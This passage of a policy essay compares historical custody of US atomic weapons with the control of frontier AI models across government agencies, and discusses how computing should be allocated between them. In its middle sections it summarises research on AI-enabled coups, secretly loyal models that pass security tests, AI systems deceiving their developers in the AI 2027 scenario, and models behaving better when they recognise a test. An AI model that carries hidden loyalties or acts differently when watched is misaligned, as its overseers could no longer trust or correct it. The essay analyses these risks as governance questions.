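The proposed first look is harder to justify than a short pause. The government needs early warning, but the warning doesn't have to go only to the NSA. The companies could also send each finding on the same day to CISA and to NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. Those two agencies would use it only to get the flaw fixed.

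## Civilian and military custody of atomic weapons

From 1947, a civilian agency with no bombers or targets of its own held the United States' first atomic bombs. The armed forces planned how to use them, but only the president could release them to the military. This kept the bombs out of the hands of those who would use them, whereas an agency that finds a secret software flaw usually keeps it until the government decides what to do, even if that agency also wants to exploit it. Within 20 years, the military had custody of the whole atomic stockpile.

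### A civilian owner for the bomb

The Army built the bomb during the Second World War under General Leslie Groves, and the May-Johnson bill of 1945 would have kept the Army in control. Many of the scientists who had worked on the bomb objected. Senator Brien McMahon took their side and proposed a commission of five civilians. According to the Arms Control Association, Groves accidentally helped them by refusing to give Congress secret information about the bomb.

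Congress passed McMahon's version as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act made the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for developing, making and keeping atomic weapons. Under section 6, the president could direct the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) traces what he calls "assertive" civilian control to this law. Feaver treats decisions about where to put a weapon and how ready to keep it as operational, so a civilian agency that held the bombs took part in military operations even in peacetime.

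The best record of what followed is a once-secret Pentagon study, *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). It recounts that in April 1947 the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, told President Truman how many bombs the country had. There were about 13, and none was assembled.

Civilian custody of atomic weapons depended on the military's cooperation. At one storage site around 1950, 11 employees of the Atomic Energy Commission worked alongside about 500 military personnel, who guarded the site and did most of the maintenance. The soldiers could easily have overpowered the civilians. The arrangement worked because the soldiers accepted the commission's authority, and because nobody could remove a bomb without someone outside the military chain of command finding out.

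### The dispute of 1948

Defense Secretary James Forrestal and Lilienthal argued over custody of atomic weapons in front of Truman on July 21, 1948, about four weeks after the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. Wainstein's *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning* describes both arguments.

Forrestal said dividing responsibility between two agencies could cause confusion and delay in a surprise attack. Crews needed regular practice with real bombs to learn the weapon's defects and to trust it. The military could also store the bombs closer to where it would need them. In a letter quoted by CrimeReads, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had already written that without custody they could promise "neither prompt nor effective employment" of the bomb.

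Lilienthal replied that the bomb was not just another weapon, because using it would have enormous political consequences around the world. He thought the law had settled who should hold it. He also argued that the bombs needed constant inspection, and that the scientists who inspected them learned how to improve them. The director of the Los Alamos laboratory doubted that soldiers could do this work.

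Truman had told Forrestal a week earlier that he did not want to have "some dashing lieutenant-colonel decide when would be the proper time to drop ...". Forrestal answered that nobody wanted to take that decision away from the president. In principle Forrestal was right, since a general could store a bomb for years without authority to use it, but Truman evidently thought that whoever held the bombs would find it easier to use them.

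Truman rejected the transfer two days after the meeting. In a public statement, he called custody of atomic weapons a proper function of the civil authorities (Truman, 1948). According to Forrestal's diary, the president privately blamed the coming election and offered to reconsider afterwards. But in April 1949, after winning the election, Truman told the commission's scientific advisers that his decision would stand. The quarrels among the armed services may have influenced him more. His budget director, James Webb, said it was "a terrible prospect" to give the bombs to "these competing, jealous, insubordinate Services".

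The military's argument about speed was fairly weak in 1948. The Air Force expected to have only two teams that could assemble bombs, and each team needed 24 to 36 hours per bomb. Preparing 50 bombs would have taken at least 25 days, so a few hours' delay in getting them from the commission would hardly have mattered. Forrestal's argument about practice was stronger, because secrecy and civilian control had kept most officers from learning how the bomb worked.

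### How custody moved to the military

The design of the early bombs made a compromise possible. The nuclear core came in a separate capsule, without which the bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion. After the Korean War began in June 1950, Truman let the military store the other parts abroad while the commission kept the capsules in the United States. By the end of July, 89 sets of these parts were in Britain.

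On April 6, 1951, Truman approved the first transfer of complete bombs, nine in all. He assigned them personally to General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, and they went to Guam in late June. The commission's chairman, Gordon Dean, had gone to the White House expecting to discuss the request, but Truman had already decided. The commission could argue against a transfer but could not veto it.

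President Eisenhower transferred far more to the military. In June 1953 he approved sending capsules to Guam and to aircraft carriers, and in December 1954 he approved a plan to spread weapons across bases at home and abroad. The balance between civilian and military custody changed quickly, according to Wainstein's figures.

| Year | Held by the commission | Held by the military | Military share |
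|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 2% |
| 1954 | 1,463 | 167 | 10% |
| 1956 | 2,262 | 1,358 | 38% |
| 1958 | 3,385 | 4,017 | 54% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |

The Pentagon's history gives a higher share for 1959, about 82%, perhaps because its figure uses a different date or includes weapons the president had approved for transfer but the military had not yet received.

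The need for speed drove most of these changes. By 1953 the Soviet Union had its own bombs and could deliver them. The commission estimated that an order to release weapons would reach a storage site 12 minutes after the president acted. The Pentagon replied that this assumed ideal conditions, and a practice alert in June 1955 revealed serious delays. From May 1956, senior commanders could trigger the transfer of all the commission's finished weapons by declaring a defence emergency, without asking the president first. This gave them possession of the weapons but did not authorise them to fire. Eisenhower made an exception to the president's personal control over use by giving advance permission to use nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States.

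Eisenhower tried to keep the largest weapons, those above 600 kilotons (roughly 40 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb), in civilian custody. This meant the Atomic Energy Commission had to station its own people at bomber bases and on ships. The Pentagon complained that spies might infer from a civilian's presence what a ship was carrying. Between June 1956 and February 1957 the commission replaced these civilians with military officers, often the commander of the ship or base. A captain could then be the commission's custodian for weapons that his own ship might have to fire. The safeguard had become mostly a formality, and in February 1959 Eisenhower ordered the commission to hand over these weapons too.

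Although the commission had no veto, its separate custody of weapons could still be useful. In February 1961 it told the new president, John F. Kennedy, that it was delaying the transfers Eisenhower had ordered four days before leaving office, so that Kennedy could review them. The Joint Chiefs protested, but the delay gave Kennedy about three months to consider the plan. In May he approved most of it but held back additional weapons meant for allied forces.

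By 1966 the commission was due to keep only 1,800 weapons, about 6% of the stockpile, and its leaders no longer saw a reason to keep them. They calculated that giving them up would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967.

How much civilian control the country lost is debatable. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, told Kennedy in 1961 that he did not think giving weapons to the Pentagon eroded civilian control. He had a point, because civilians ran the Pentagon too. But Pentagon officials were responsible for winning a war and the Atomic Energy Commission was not, so the commission was freer to object when military plans required weapons to be ready sooner or in more places.

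### Coded locks

The problem was worst in Europe, where allied aircraft and missiles carried American warheads. By 1960 some allied squadrons kept two aircraft armed and ready to leave within 15 minutes, with an American custodian nearby. Chet Holifield, a senior member of Congress's atomic energy committee, thought the United States lost custody as soon as such a plane took off. He led a tour of the bases late that year, and his group reported that the Pentagon had introduced these alerts without properly informing Congress. The group recommended permissive action links.

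A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a weapon or its controls. The crew can hold, move and maintain the weapon but can't arm it without a code that someone higher up controls. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, says Kennedy and his adviser McGeorge Bundy stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way. Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon, or that there might be "a psychotic attempt to fire one".

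On June 6, 1962, Kennedy signed *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), which committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, including those for American forces. The following March, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the lock programme ahead of most other government work.

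The locks restored a physical separation between holding a weapon and using it, and they delayed an authorised launch less than fetching the weapon from a civilian storehouse would. They can stop a rogue officer only if the people who hold the code keep it from the crew, and they don't replace the commission's role in questioning the president about whether a new deployment is wise. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* explains that the weapons now belong to the military arsenal but only the president can order their use.

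### Does the comparison work for AI?

Most writers who compare AI with nuclear weapons focus on rival countries rather than rival agencies. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, then leading OpenAI, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the most powerful AI projects would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compared advanced AI chips to the uranium and plutonium in a bomb and wanted governments to track the chips. Narayanan and Kapoor rejected this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that governments would struggle to confine AI to a few holders because so many people already know how to build it, and that relying on a few holders would create single points of failure.

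The comparison between atomic weapons and AI is weakest on everyday use. A bomb can deter an enemy for 20 years without leaving its bunker, so the country lost little by having a separate agency lock it up. An AI model has to be running to find software flaws or plan convoys, and a president could not approve thousands of requests a day. A separate agency holding the model would have to approve whole categories of work in advance, as Eisenhower did for air defence, and those categories would tend to grow.

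Counting is also a much weaker safeguard for a model than for bombs. If one of the 13 bombs had disappeared in 1947, the commission would have counted 12, but someone who copies a model's files leaves the original in place. Chips are easier to count, which is why Hendrycks and his co-authors concentrate on them. A neutral office that ran the secure data centres could control much of what agencies did with the largest models, even if it couldn't be sure that nobody had a copy.

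The commission owned every American bomb, but companies own the frontier models, keep their own copies and sell access to other customers. A government custodian would control only the government's use of the models. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was in a position somewhat like the commission's, since it held Mythos and agencies had to ask for it. Unlike Anthropic, however, the commission answered to the president and had nothing to sell.

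Separating the capsule from the rest of the weapon may be a better guide for AI than the storehouse. The NSA, for example, could hold a model that searches software for flaws, while another office held the passwords and network connections needed to break into a foreign server. The NSA could then search on its own but would need the other office to break in. Some proposals would also require several people to authorise a break-in. This separation would be less secure than the one in the 1950s, because an analyst can carry a description of a flaw to another computer, and nobody could do that with a plutonium core.

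Pressure for speed would probably weaken these arrangements too. If attackers' AI agents can get through a network in minutes, defenders will ask, with good reason, for advance permission to act. The government could give it freely to an agency repairing its own systems, where a mistake does limited harm to others. It should be more reluctant to permit operations on other people's networks, and it should set an end date in writing. The custody transfers of the 1950s had no end date, and each one made the next easier to justify.

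## One controller or several

After the armed forces took over the atomic stockpile, the president still decided whether to use it. The United States has no comparable arrangement for frontier models. An obvious remedy is to put one official or office in charge of the government's most capable systems. That would solve some of the problems of 2026, but it would also make the office very powerful, and a mistake there would affect every agency.

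The government could also centralise some powers and not others. For example, one office could control tasking while agencies kept buying from several companies and more than one body tested the models.

### The risks of separate systems

Separate systems waste money mainly because agencies are rarely all busy at once. Suppose five agencies each need 20 units of classified computing in an ordinary week and 100 in a crisis. If each builds enough for its own crisis, the government pays for 500 units. If they share, and only one has a crisis at a time, 180 units are enough. The saving disappears in a war that keeps all five busy, so a shared system needs a way to decide which agencies get priority.

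Separate deals also favour agencies with money, engineers and contacts. These are often not the agencies the public most depends on, as CISA's late access to Mythos showed. An agency without good tools then has fewer results to show when it asks for funds. The Brennan Center, in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), noted in June that the White House wanted to cut CISA's budget by a further $700 million. The agency had lacked a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office.

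Agencies' safeguards will differ as well. One agency may log every request and keep its model away from Americans' messages, while another does neither. When the two exchange results, some of the material ends up under the weaker rules. Thieves would also target the agency with the worst security, and a stolen model works equally well no matter which agency it came from.

An agency that dislikes a safeguard can look for a supplier that doesn't insist on it, which puts pressure on every supplier to relax its terms. The evidence for this from 2026 is mixed, since OpenAI's written limits were no looser than those the Pentagon had refused to accept from Anthropic. Agencies can also turn to one another for legal authority they lack. If the FBI's model refused to turn purchased phone records into profiles of people at a protest, agents might ask a military intelligence unit whose contract had no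 such limit. Each agency could then claim that it had followed its own rules.

AI agents from different agencies could also work against each other. For example, a CIA AI agent might be secretly copying messages from an arms dealer's server. An FBI AI agent investigating the same dealer could detect the unusual traffic, misidentify it as a criminal gang's and warn the company that hosts the server. In 2008, officials at least knew that taking down the Saudi forum would ruin the CIA's work there. Two AI agents could do similar damage in minutes, before either agency knew the other was involved.

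Finally, nobody sees how the model behaves across all the agencies. If eight agencies use the same model and it exceeds its instructions once a month in each, every agency sees an occasional glitch. Someone with all eight sets of records would see a fault that occurs about twice a week.

Defenders have already received access late, and contract terms have already been uneven. Clashes between American agencies' AI agents have been predicted but not publicly reported, and they become more likely as agencies let their systems act without waiting for people.

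### The risks of a single controller

The worst risk is that a leader or a small group uses the system to seize or keep power. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse to help. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) calls this dependence a significant safeguard against tyranny and warns that obedient AI systems could remove it.

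*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research institute Forethought, describes three ways advanced AI could make a coup easier. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a model, which would pass its security tests and later act for that person, perhaps while running military robots. A few people could gain exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking.

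Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AI companies enforce rules against such misuse, audit models for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several parties. They say governments should set principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise the leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Trump also told agencies to use several suppliers in NSPM-11, but he was worried about companies' power over the government. Davidson and his co-authors are at least as worried about officials who control the only good system.

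Having several agencies protects less than having several suppliers, because the same president is in charge of the Pentagon, the CIA and CISA and can usually replace their leaders. Separate agencies still help a little, because a plot that needs five agencies' systems involves more people, any of whom might refuse or talk to a reporter.

Sharing one system also creates a single point of failure. When Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 in June, agencies with other models could continue much of their work. If every agency had depended on Mythos 5, the whole government would have lost its best tool at once. A shared system would also contain every agency's requests, so a spy who broke in could learn what the NSA was targeting and which weaknesses worried the Treasury.

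Centralisation can also remove rival opinions. If five agencies ask the same model whether a foreign army is about to invade, their five reports may contain only one judgement. Separate agencies can have the same problem if they all buy their models from one company.

In Forethought's earlier paper *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson considered a larger version of this question. They asked whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. They concluded that a merger would probably be harmful on balance, though they were very unsure. It would reduce racing between Western companies, but it might make China speed up. The effect on theft was also unclear. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more government help, but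 it would be a more valuable target and might attract more serious attacks. Some of the risk also depends on total size, since more staff and buildings give attackers more ways in.

The main argument for having several projects instead of one is the risk of concentrated power. Rival projects have the skill and the motive to expose each other's wrongdoing. A single project could have formal checks and balances, but its leaders might ignore them once the project was powerful enough. Competition is harder to end, because companies must compete to survive.

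They were writing about who builds AI, whereas American agencies mostly buy it. A single controller within the government would leave the rival companies in place, so it would be less dangerous than a single AGI project. But their point about paper safeguards still applies, because a president can rewrite a controller's charter in a day, as Trump did when he replaced Biden's memorandum. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) later examined a project that several governments would run together, but Forethought published it as unfinished work that it didn't plan to continue. Sharing control among governments would not settle which American agency goes first.

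The scenario *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, shows how much might depend on a small committee. In the story, a leading company's AI systems may be deceiving it, and a joint committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using them. In one ending, the committee keeps using them and humanity loses control. In the other, the committee slows down and humanity survives, but a handful of people then direct the most powerful technology in the world. The story is fiction, not evidence about real committees, but it illustrates that a committee overseeing an AI system can itself lack oversight.

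### Does overlap make government safer?

The political scientist Martin Landau thought that overlapping agencies, which reformers usually treat as waste, could make government reliable even if each agency was not. His 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, begins with an airliner that had landed safely with a faulty rudder because the pilot could make up for it with other parts of the aircraft.

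He relied on the mathematician John von Neumann's result that adding backup parts at a steady rate makes the chance of total failure fall exponentially, according to Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a post on a blog about military purchasing. For example, if three agencies test a model and each has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Without backups, a process with 100 steps that each work 99% of the time succeeds only 36.6% of the time.

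Overlap also helps people notice mistakes. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes Landau's claim that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error. The post adds its own example, in which the Pentagon was paying more than $400 million per rocket launch on average, and it became clear how excessive that was only when SpaceX offered launches for under $100 million. Similarly, an agency with only one AI model can't easily tell whether the model is bad at a task or the task is hard.

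But the 0.8% figure assumes that the three agencies fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose that in 5% of cases all three miss the danger because they used the same supplier's model to design their tests. Even if each agency's overall failure rate stays at 20%, the chance that all three miss the danger rises to about 5.4%. Adding more agencies that use the same model cannot bring it below 5%.

Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, raised this objection and two others while studying proposals to add guards at American nuclear sites after September 11. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, explains all three with everyday cases. Backups can share a weakness, like the three hydraulic lines that ran through the same part of a DC-10 airliner. People also take less care when they know that others will check. More than 100 people had reviewed NASA's Genesis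 spacecraft before it crashed, apparently because of switches installed upside down. Finally, people who feel safer take bigger risks. Norman adds that the most dedicated workers get around rules that slow them down. An analyst facing a deadline might paste secret material into an unapproved model because the shared one has a queue.

How much these problems matter depends on numbers that nobody has measured well. Bunn (2004) reworked Sagan's example of careless guards, in which one guard alone is 75% effective, in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. The table shows the chance that at least one guard does the job, calculated from three of Bunn's assumptions.

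| Guards | Each extra guard takes 15 points off everyone's effectiveness | Each extra guard cuts it by 15% of its current level | Each extra guard cuts it by 5% of its current level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The best number of guards is two on Sagan's assumption (second column). A slightly different formula with the same 15% gives five, and adding a sixth does hardly any harm. Bunn found the milder formulas more plausible because experienced operators worldwide use large guard forces. He also pointed out that a bigger force makes it possible to require two people for every critical action, and that one traitor among twenty guards does less damage than one among five. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008), a later computer simulation, supported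 two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but a simulation can't supply the missing measurements either. Bunn suggested collecting data from mock attacks. Agencies could collect similar data by planting known faults in AI systems and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Landau's argument best suits jobs in which one success is enough, such as finding a fault. When one failure is enough to cause harm, overlap adds risk. If each of five agencies has a 3% chance per year of letting an AI agent do serious damage abroad, and each can act alone, the chance of at least one such accident is about 14% per year. So overlap among testers and critics is much easier to defend than overlap among agencies that can send an AI agent into other people's networks.

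Doran (2011), in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, made a similar distinction for government programmes in general. He favoured reforms that would let Congress develop competing designs for a programme but discourage it from carrying out several at once. He also doubted that Congress usually chooses overlap for Landau's reasons. At the time the government had 82 programmes to improve the quality of teachers, and Doran attributed such duplication to congressional committees protecting their own jurisdictions. This kind of overlap may still catch errors, even though Congress did not create it for that purpose.

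### Law-following AI and an order without authority

One proposal would make both arrangements safer by changing the AI system. O'Keefe and his co-authors want governments to use only "law-following" AI agents in sensitive work. Such an agent serves the person or office that uses it but refuses to break a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They call the alternative an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it could get its user into trouble.

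They start from the fact that fear of punishment restrains human officials. Prosecutors can charge an officer who carries out a criminal order, but they can't charge software. In one of their examples, an AI system running a state prison withholds a prisoner's medicine and tricks the medical staff into going along, and the prisoner loses some eyesight. A human warden would face a lawsuit, but with an AI in charge and the state immune, the prisoner would have nobody to sue. They therefore want the law to bar an AI agent from such a post unless it demonstrably follows the law.

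One hard test of the idea is an order that looks lawful but comes from an agency without the authority to give it. Suppose hackers are attacking American hospitals from a rented server abroad, and a CISA official tells a shared AI agent to break into the server and delete the hackers' tools. The request is urgent and well meant, and defending networks is CISA's job. But the federal law against hacking exempts lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, and CISA is neither. The military could give the same command under authority delegated by the president.

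An AI henchman would work out that the hackers are unlikely to complain, and break in. A law-following agent should refuse if the requesting office lacks the authority, but it can only tell if it knows who is asking and what that office may do. The command doesn't contain that information, so someone outside the model has to keep an accurate list of each agency's powers and check that the requester works there. A shared system makes this harder, because the same model should accept the command from one user and refuse it from another.

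Suppose CISA's lawyers attach a memo arguing that the operation counts as protective work and is therefore legal. O'Keefe and his co-authors consider letting the AI agent rely on its own reading of the law, but worry that it might reach very unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule. But they acknowledge that many rules binding the executive branch will probably never come before a court. CISA's operation could easily escape court review too, since the server's owner might never learn who broke in.

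The president could go further and declare that CISA has the authority. Presidents can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. O'Keefe and his co-authors leave open whether Congress could require AI agents to refuse such an interpretation without intruding on the president's powers. If AI agents must accept it, they offer little protection against a president who wants to abuse them. But if they may refuse it, whoever writes their legal instructions has power over the president. If judges have the final say instead, a single district judge might change how every government AI agent behaves.

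After the D.C. Circuit's ruling in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a supplier that trained its model to reject illegal orders might risk a supply chain designation if the Pentagon disagreed about which orders were illegal. Congress could remove that risk by requiring suppliers to train their models this way.

Testing is the other difficulty. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want the government to verify that an AI agent obeys the law, even when told not to, before giving it any official power. But a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would on a real job. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, examined both the technical constraints on the proposal and the legal question of how something that isn't a legal person can have duties. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and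 colleagues, 2026) brought together 32 contributors but still described the technology only as "plausibly desirable".

Even an AI agent that followed the law perfectly would not solve the agencies' main problem, because an agent that refused only illegal orders could have accepted both the CIA's job and the military's job on the Saudi forum.

### What Congress, inspectors general and courts can see

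If neither the controller nor the AI system can be fully trusted, someone outside has to be able to see what they are doing. Several bodies can see part of agencies' secret use of AI.

| Body | What it can see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional intelligence committees | Briefings on spying and covert action | They depend heavily on what agencies tell them |
| Congressional defence committees | Written notice of sensitive military cyber operations, normally within 48 hours | An AI agent may have finished long before |
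| Inspectors general | Their own agency's records, including secret ones | Some agency heads can block an inquiry on security grounds |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | The government's requests and rules for surveillance | It usually hears only the government's side |
| Ordinary federal courts | Whatever the parties bring to a case | People rarely know that an agency used AI on them |

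Inspectors general are best placed to see how agencies use AI day to day, because they can request logs and interview staff. But the Pentagon's inspector general doesn't audit the Treasury, so if agencies shared a model, several inspectors would each have access to only part of its record. A single controller would make their work easier, provided its inspector could review every agency's requests.

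Courts see much less. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance law because the people who brought it couldn't show that the government was intercepting their messages or was certain to. If an AI model secretly combined someone's phone records, that person would face the same obstacle. The public learned a good deal about the military's use of Claude from the Anthropic case, but only because a rich company had its own reasons to sue. The case was about the company's rights, and no court had to decide whether a particular use of Claude was legal.

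Congress has the most power but has used little of it. Amy Zegart, a scholar of intelligence, argued ten years after the September 11 attacks that Congress had reformed itself less than the CIA or FBI. She blamed Congress's limited expertise and weak control over intelligence budgets, and thought the system served members' re-election and committees' jurisdictions better than it served the country. AI makes the shortage of expertise worse, as Senator Warner's apparent misunderstanding of the Mythos test suggests.

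Congress divides the subject in the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year. Section 6603, reproduced in the ETO AGORA database of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, requires the intelligence community to apply its AI policies as far as possible to public models that it runs on classified networks. The community's chief AI officer must set testing standards in proportion to risk, covering lawfulness and safety as well as performance. The officer must also set standards for secure sites where models can be tested before agencies acquire them. The section doesn't authorise intelligence officials to order a supplier to make a model favour a particular viewpoint.

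These rules are useful, but Congress wrote that they don't affect any agency outside the intelligence community. General Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, would have to follow them only at the NSA. The common uses listed in the section, translation and recognising objects in pictures, are very different from the hacking that agencies argued about in 2026. The section also doesn't require agencies to tell each other or Congress how they divide their use of a model.

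The Brennan Center called Congress "missing in action" and pointed out that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them. It also asked what would happen if the government's 30 days of early access ran out before testing was finished, or if the testers and the developer disagreed about a fix. An independent authority could settle such disputes, and agencies would have less reason to suspect it of wanting the model for itself. But its job would be to decide whether a model was safe to release, so the agencies would still need a rule for sharing the model.

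## Writing an allocation rule, with a worked example

A rule for sharing a model has to specify which agencies get less than they asked for when requests exceed the available computing. No public figures show how much classified computing American agencies have or how much they want, so this example is invented.

Suppose a secure data centre can supply a shared model with 1,000 units of computing a week. Five offices ask for a total of 1,600 units, and a committee has ranked their work. The operator could give every office the same percentage of its request, which here is 62.5%. It could follow strict priority, filling the top-ranked request completely, then the second, and so on until nothing is left. Or it could guarantee each office 100 units and hand out the other 500 in order of rank.

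| Rank and work | Request | Proportional shares | Strict priority | Floor, then priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Military planning | 500 | 312.5 | 500 | 500 |
| 2. Signals intelligence | 400 | 250 | 400 | 200 |
| 3. Civilian cyber defence | 300 | 187.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 4. Intelligence analysis | 250 | 156.25 | 0 | 100 |
| 5. Safety testing | 150 | 93.75 | 0 | 100 |

Every rule leaves 600 units of requests unfilled. More chips would solve that, and the compute roadmap the president ordered in June may eventually lead to more chips.

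Proportional sharing works badly for jobs that are useless until complete, even though it looks the fairest. If each request were one such job, none would finish that week under proportional sharing, two would finish under strict priority and one would finish under the floor rule. Searching software for flaws is different, because half a search still finds some flaws. An office can also spread a job over several weeks. Under the floor rule, safety testing would finish its 150 units of work in the second week, but under strict priority it would not start while the offices above it kept asking for the same amounts.

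### When an office exaggerates

Now suppose signals intelligence still needs 400 units but asks for 800.

| Rule | Signals intelligence gets, asking for 400 | Signals intelligence gets, asking for 800 | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional shares | 250 | 400 | All four other offices |
| Strict priority | 400 | 500 | Civilian cyber defence, which falls from 100 to 0 |
| Floor, then priority | 200 | 200 | Nobody |

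Under proportional sharing, signals intelligence must request 800 units to get the 400 it needs if the other offices request honestly, which they have little reason to do. If all five offices double their requests, each gets what it would have got if all had told the truth, but the operator no longer knows how much anyone needs. It might even ask Congress for twice as many chips as the work requires.

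Strict priority has a different fault. Signals intelligence gets 100 units more than it can use well, and civilian cyber defence stops work.

The floor rule withstands an exaggerated request from signals intelligence partly because of the numbers in this example. Capacity runs out while the operator is serving that office, so a bigger request from it changes nothing. But if military planning asked for 1,000 units instead of 500, it would get 600, and signals intelligence would drop to its floor of 100. A floor limits how much the other offices can lose, but the operator would also need a ceiling to stop the top-ranked office from exaggerating.

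A fourth rule removes the reward for exaggerating. The operator offers every office an equal share, then divides whatever an office doesn't need equally among the rest. Network engineers call this max-min fairness. In the example, safety testing gets its full 150 and the other four get 212.5 each. Signals intelligence would still get 212.5 if it asked for 800 or 8,000.

The drawback is that this rule treats planning a war and summarising reports as equally important. The committee can correct that by giving some work more weight. If military planning counts double, it gets 340 units, safety testing still gets 150, and the other three offices fall to 170 each. The military planning office then gains 127.5 units by persuading the committee to raise its weight, without inflating its request.

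### The fight over the ranking

Any rule that resists padded requests gives the offices a stronger reason to fight over the ranking. Under strict priority, moving civilian cyber defence from third place to second would raise its share from 100 units to 300 and cut signals intelligence from 400 to 200. With a floor of 100, the same change would move only 100 units. The floor halves what the two offices stand to win or lose, which is a good argument for having one even for someone who doesn't care about fairness.

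An office can also move up the ranking by describing its work differently. Intelligence analysis is fourth and gets nothing under strict priority. Suppose its managers say that all 250 units support a military plan, and the operator accepts this. The top rank then takes 750 units, signals intelligence gets the remaining 250, and civilian cyber defence gets nothing. The managers may be telling the truth, because analysts do support military plans. The National Intelligence Priorities Framework could help the operator judge how much a subject matters, but somebody would still have to decide whether a job served that subject.

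The committee could rank individual jobs instead of offices. That would prevent a trivial military request from displacing an urgent search of hospital software, but the committee couldn't examine thousands of jobs a week. It would be more workable for the committee to rank a few categories of work and let the offices label their own jobs. Inspectors would check a sample afterwards, and an office with too many false labels would get only its guaranteed minimum the following week.

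### How the government ranks defence orders

The United States already has a simple ranking for orders of industrial goods. The Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which the Commerce Department administers under the Defense Production Act, determines whose orders private suppliers fill first. Under *Subpart 11.6* of the federal purchasing rules, an order rated "DO" goes ahead of any unrated order, and one rated "DX" goes ahead of both. Orders with the same rating rank equally.

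The vast majority of Pentagon contracts carry the lower rating, DO, according to NDIA, a trade association for defence companies, so it hardly distinguishes one military order from another. Very few programmes get the top rating, DX, which the Secretary of Defense grants. DX probably keeps its value because so few people can grant it. But a shared AI system couldn't copy this arrangement, since CISA and the Treasury would object to the Pentagon deciding who came first.

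Because so many orders rank equally, the rules for breaking ties matter a good deal. Under the regulation, *Part 700—Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, a supplier that can't fill two equally rated orders on time starts with the one due first. It also bars buyers from using a rating to get more than they need, or to get it earlier than they need it. Someone drafting a rule for AI would want both provisions, because if the five offices in the example had the same rating and the earliest deadline came first, each would have a reason to claim an earlier deadline than it needed.

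eCFR's *§ 700.16 Changes or cancellations of priority ratings and rated orders* also allows either Commerce or whoever placed an order to change or cancel its rating. If the rating is raised, the supplier must give the order higher priority only from the day the supplier learns of the change. An AI operator could apply the same principle, so that an office moving up the ranking couldn't claim the computing it had missed in earlier weeks.

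The Interior Department adopted a version of these procedures for energy this month. Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026) reports that a supplier generally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. For certain emergency orders it has two days. An AI operator couldn't wait even two days, so it would have to apply its ranking automatically and hear objections later.

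The system also depends on a law that expires. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) noted that most powers under the Defense Production Act were due to end on September 30. Haynes Boone, a law firm, explained that agencies can't issue new rated contracts during a lapse, though they can arguably still place rated orders under some existing ones. Interior's December rule suggests that the powers survived in some form. A rule for AI should specify what happens to the queue if its legal authority runs out. Otherwise, each office would probably go back to making whatever private arrangement it could.

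### How the Energy Department divides its supercomputers

The Energy Department's supercomputers are a closer precedent, because the department has to divide computing time among groups that all want more. *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026) describes the current split for the department's most powerful machines, including Frontier at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Aurora at Argonne in Illinois.

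| Programme | Share of time | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
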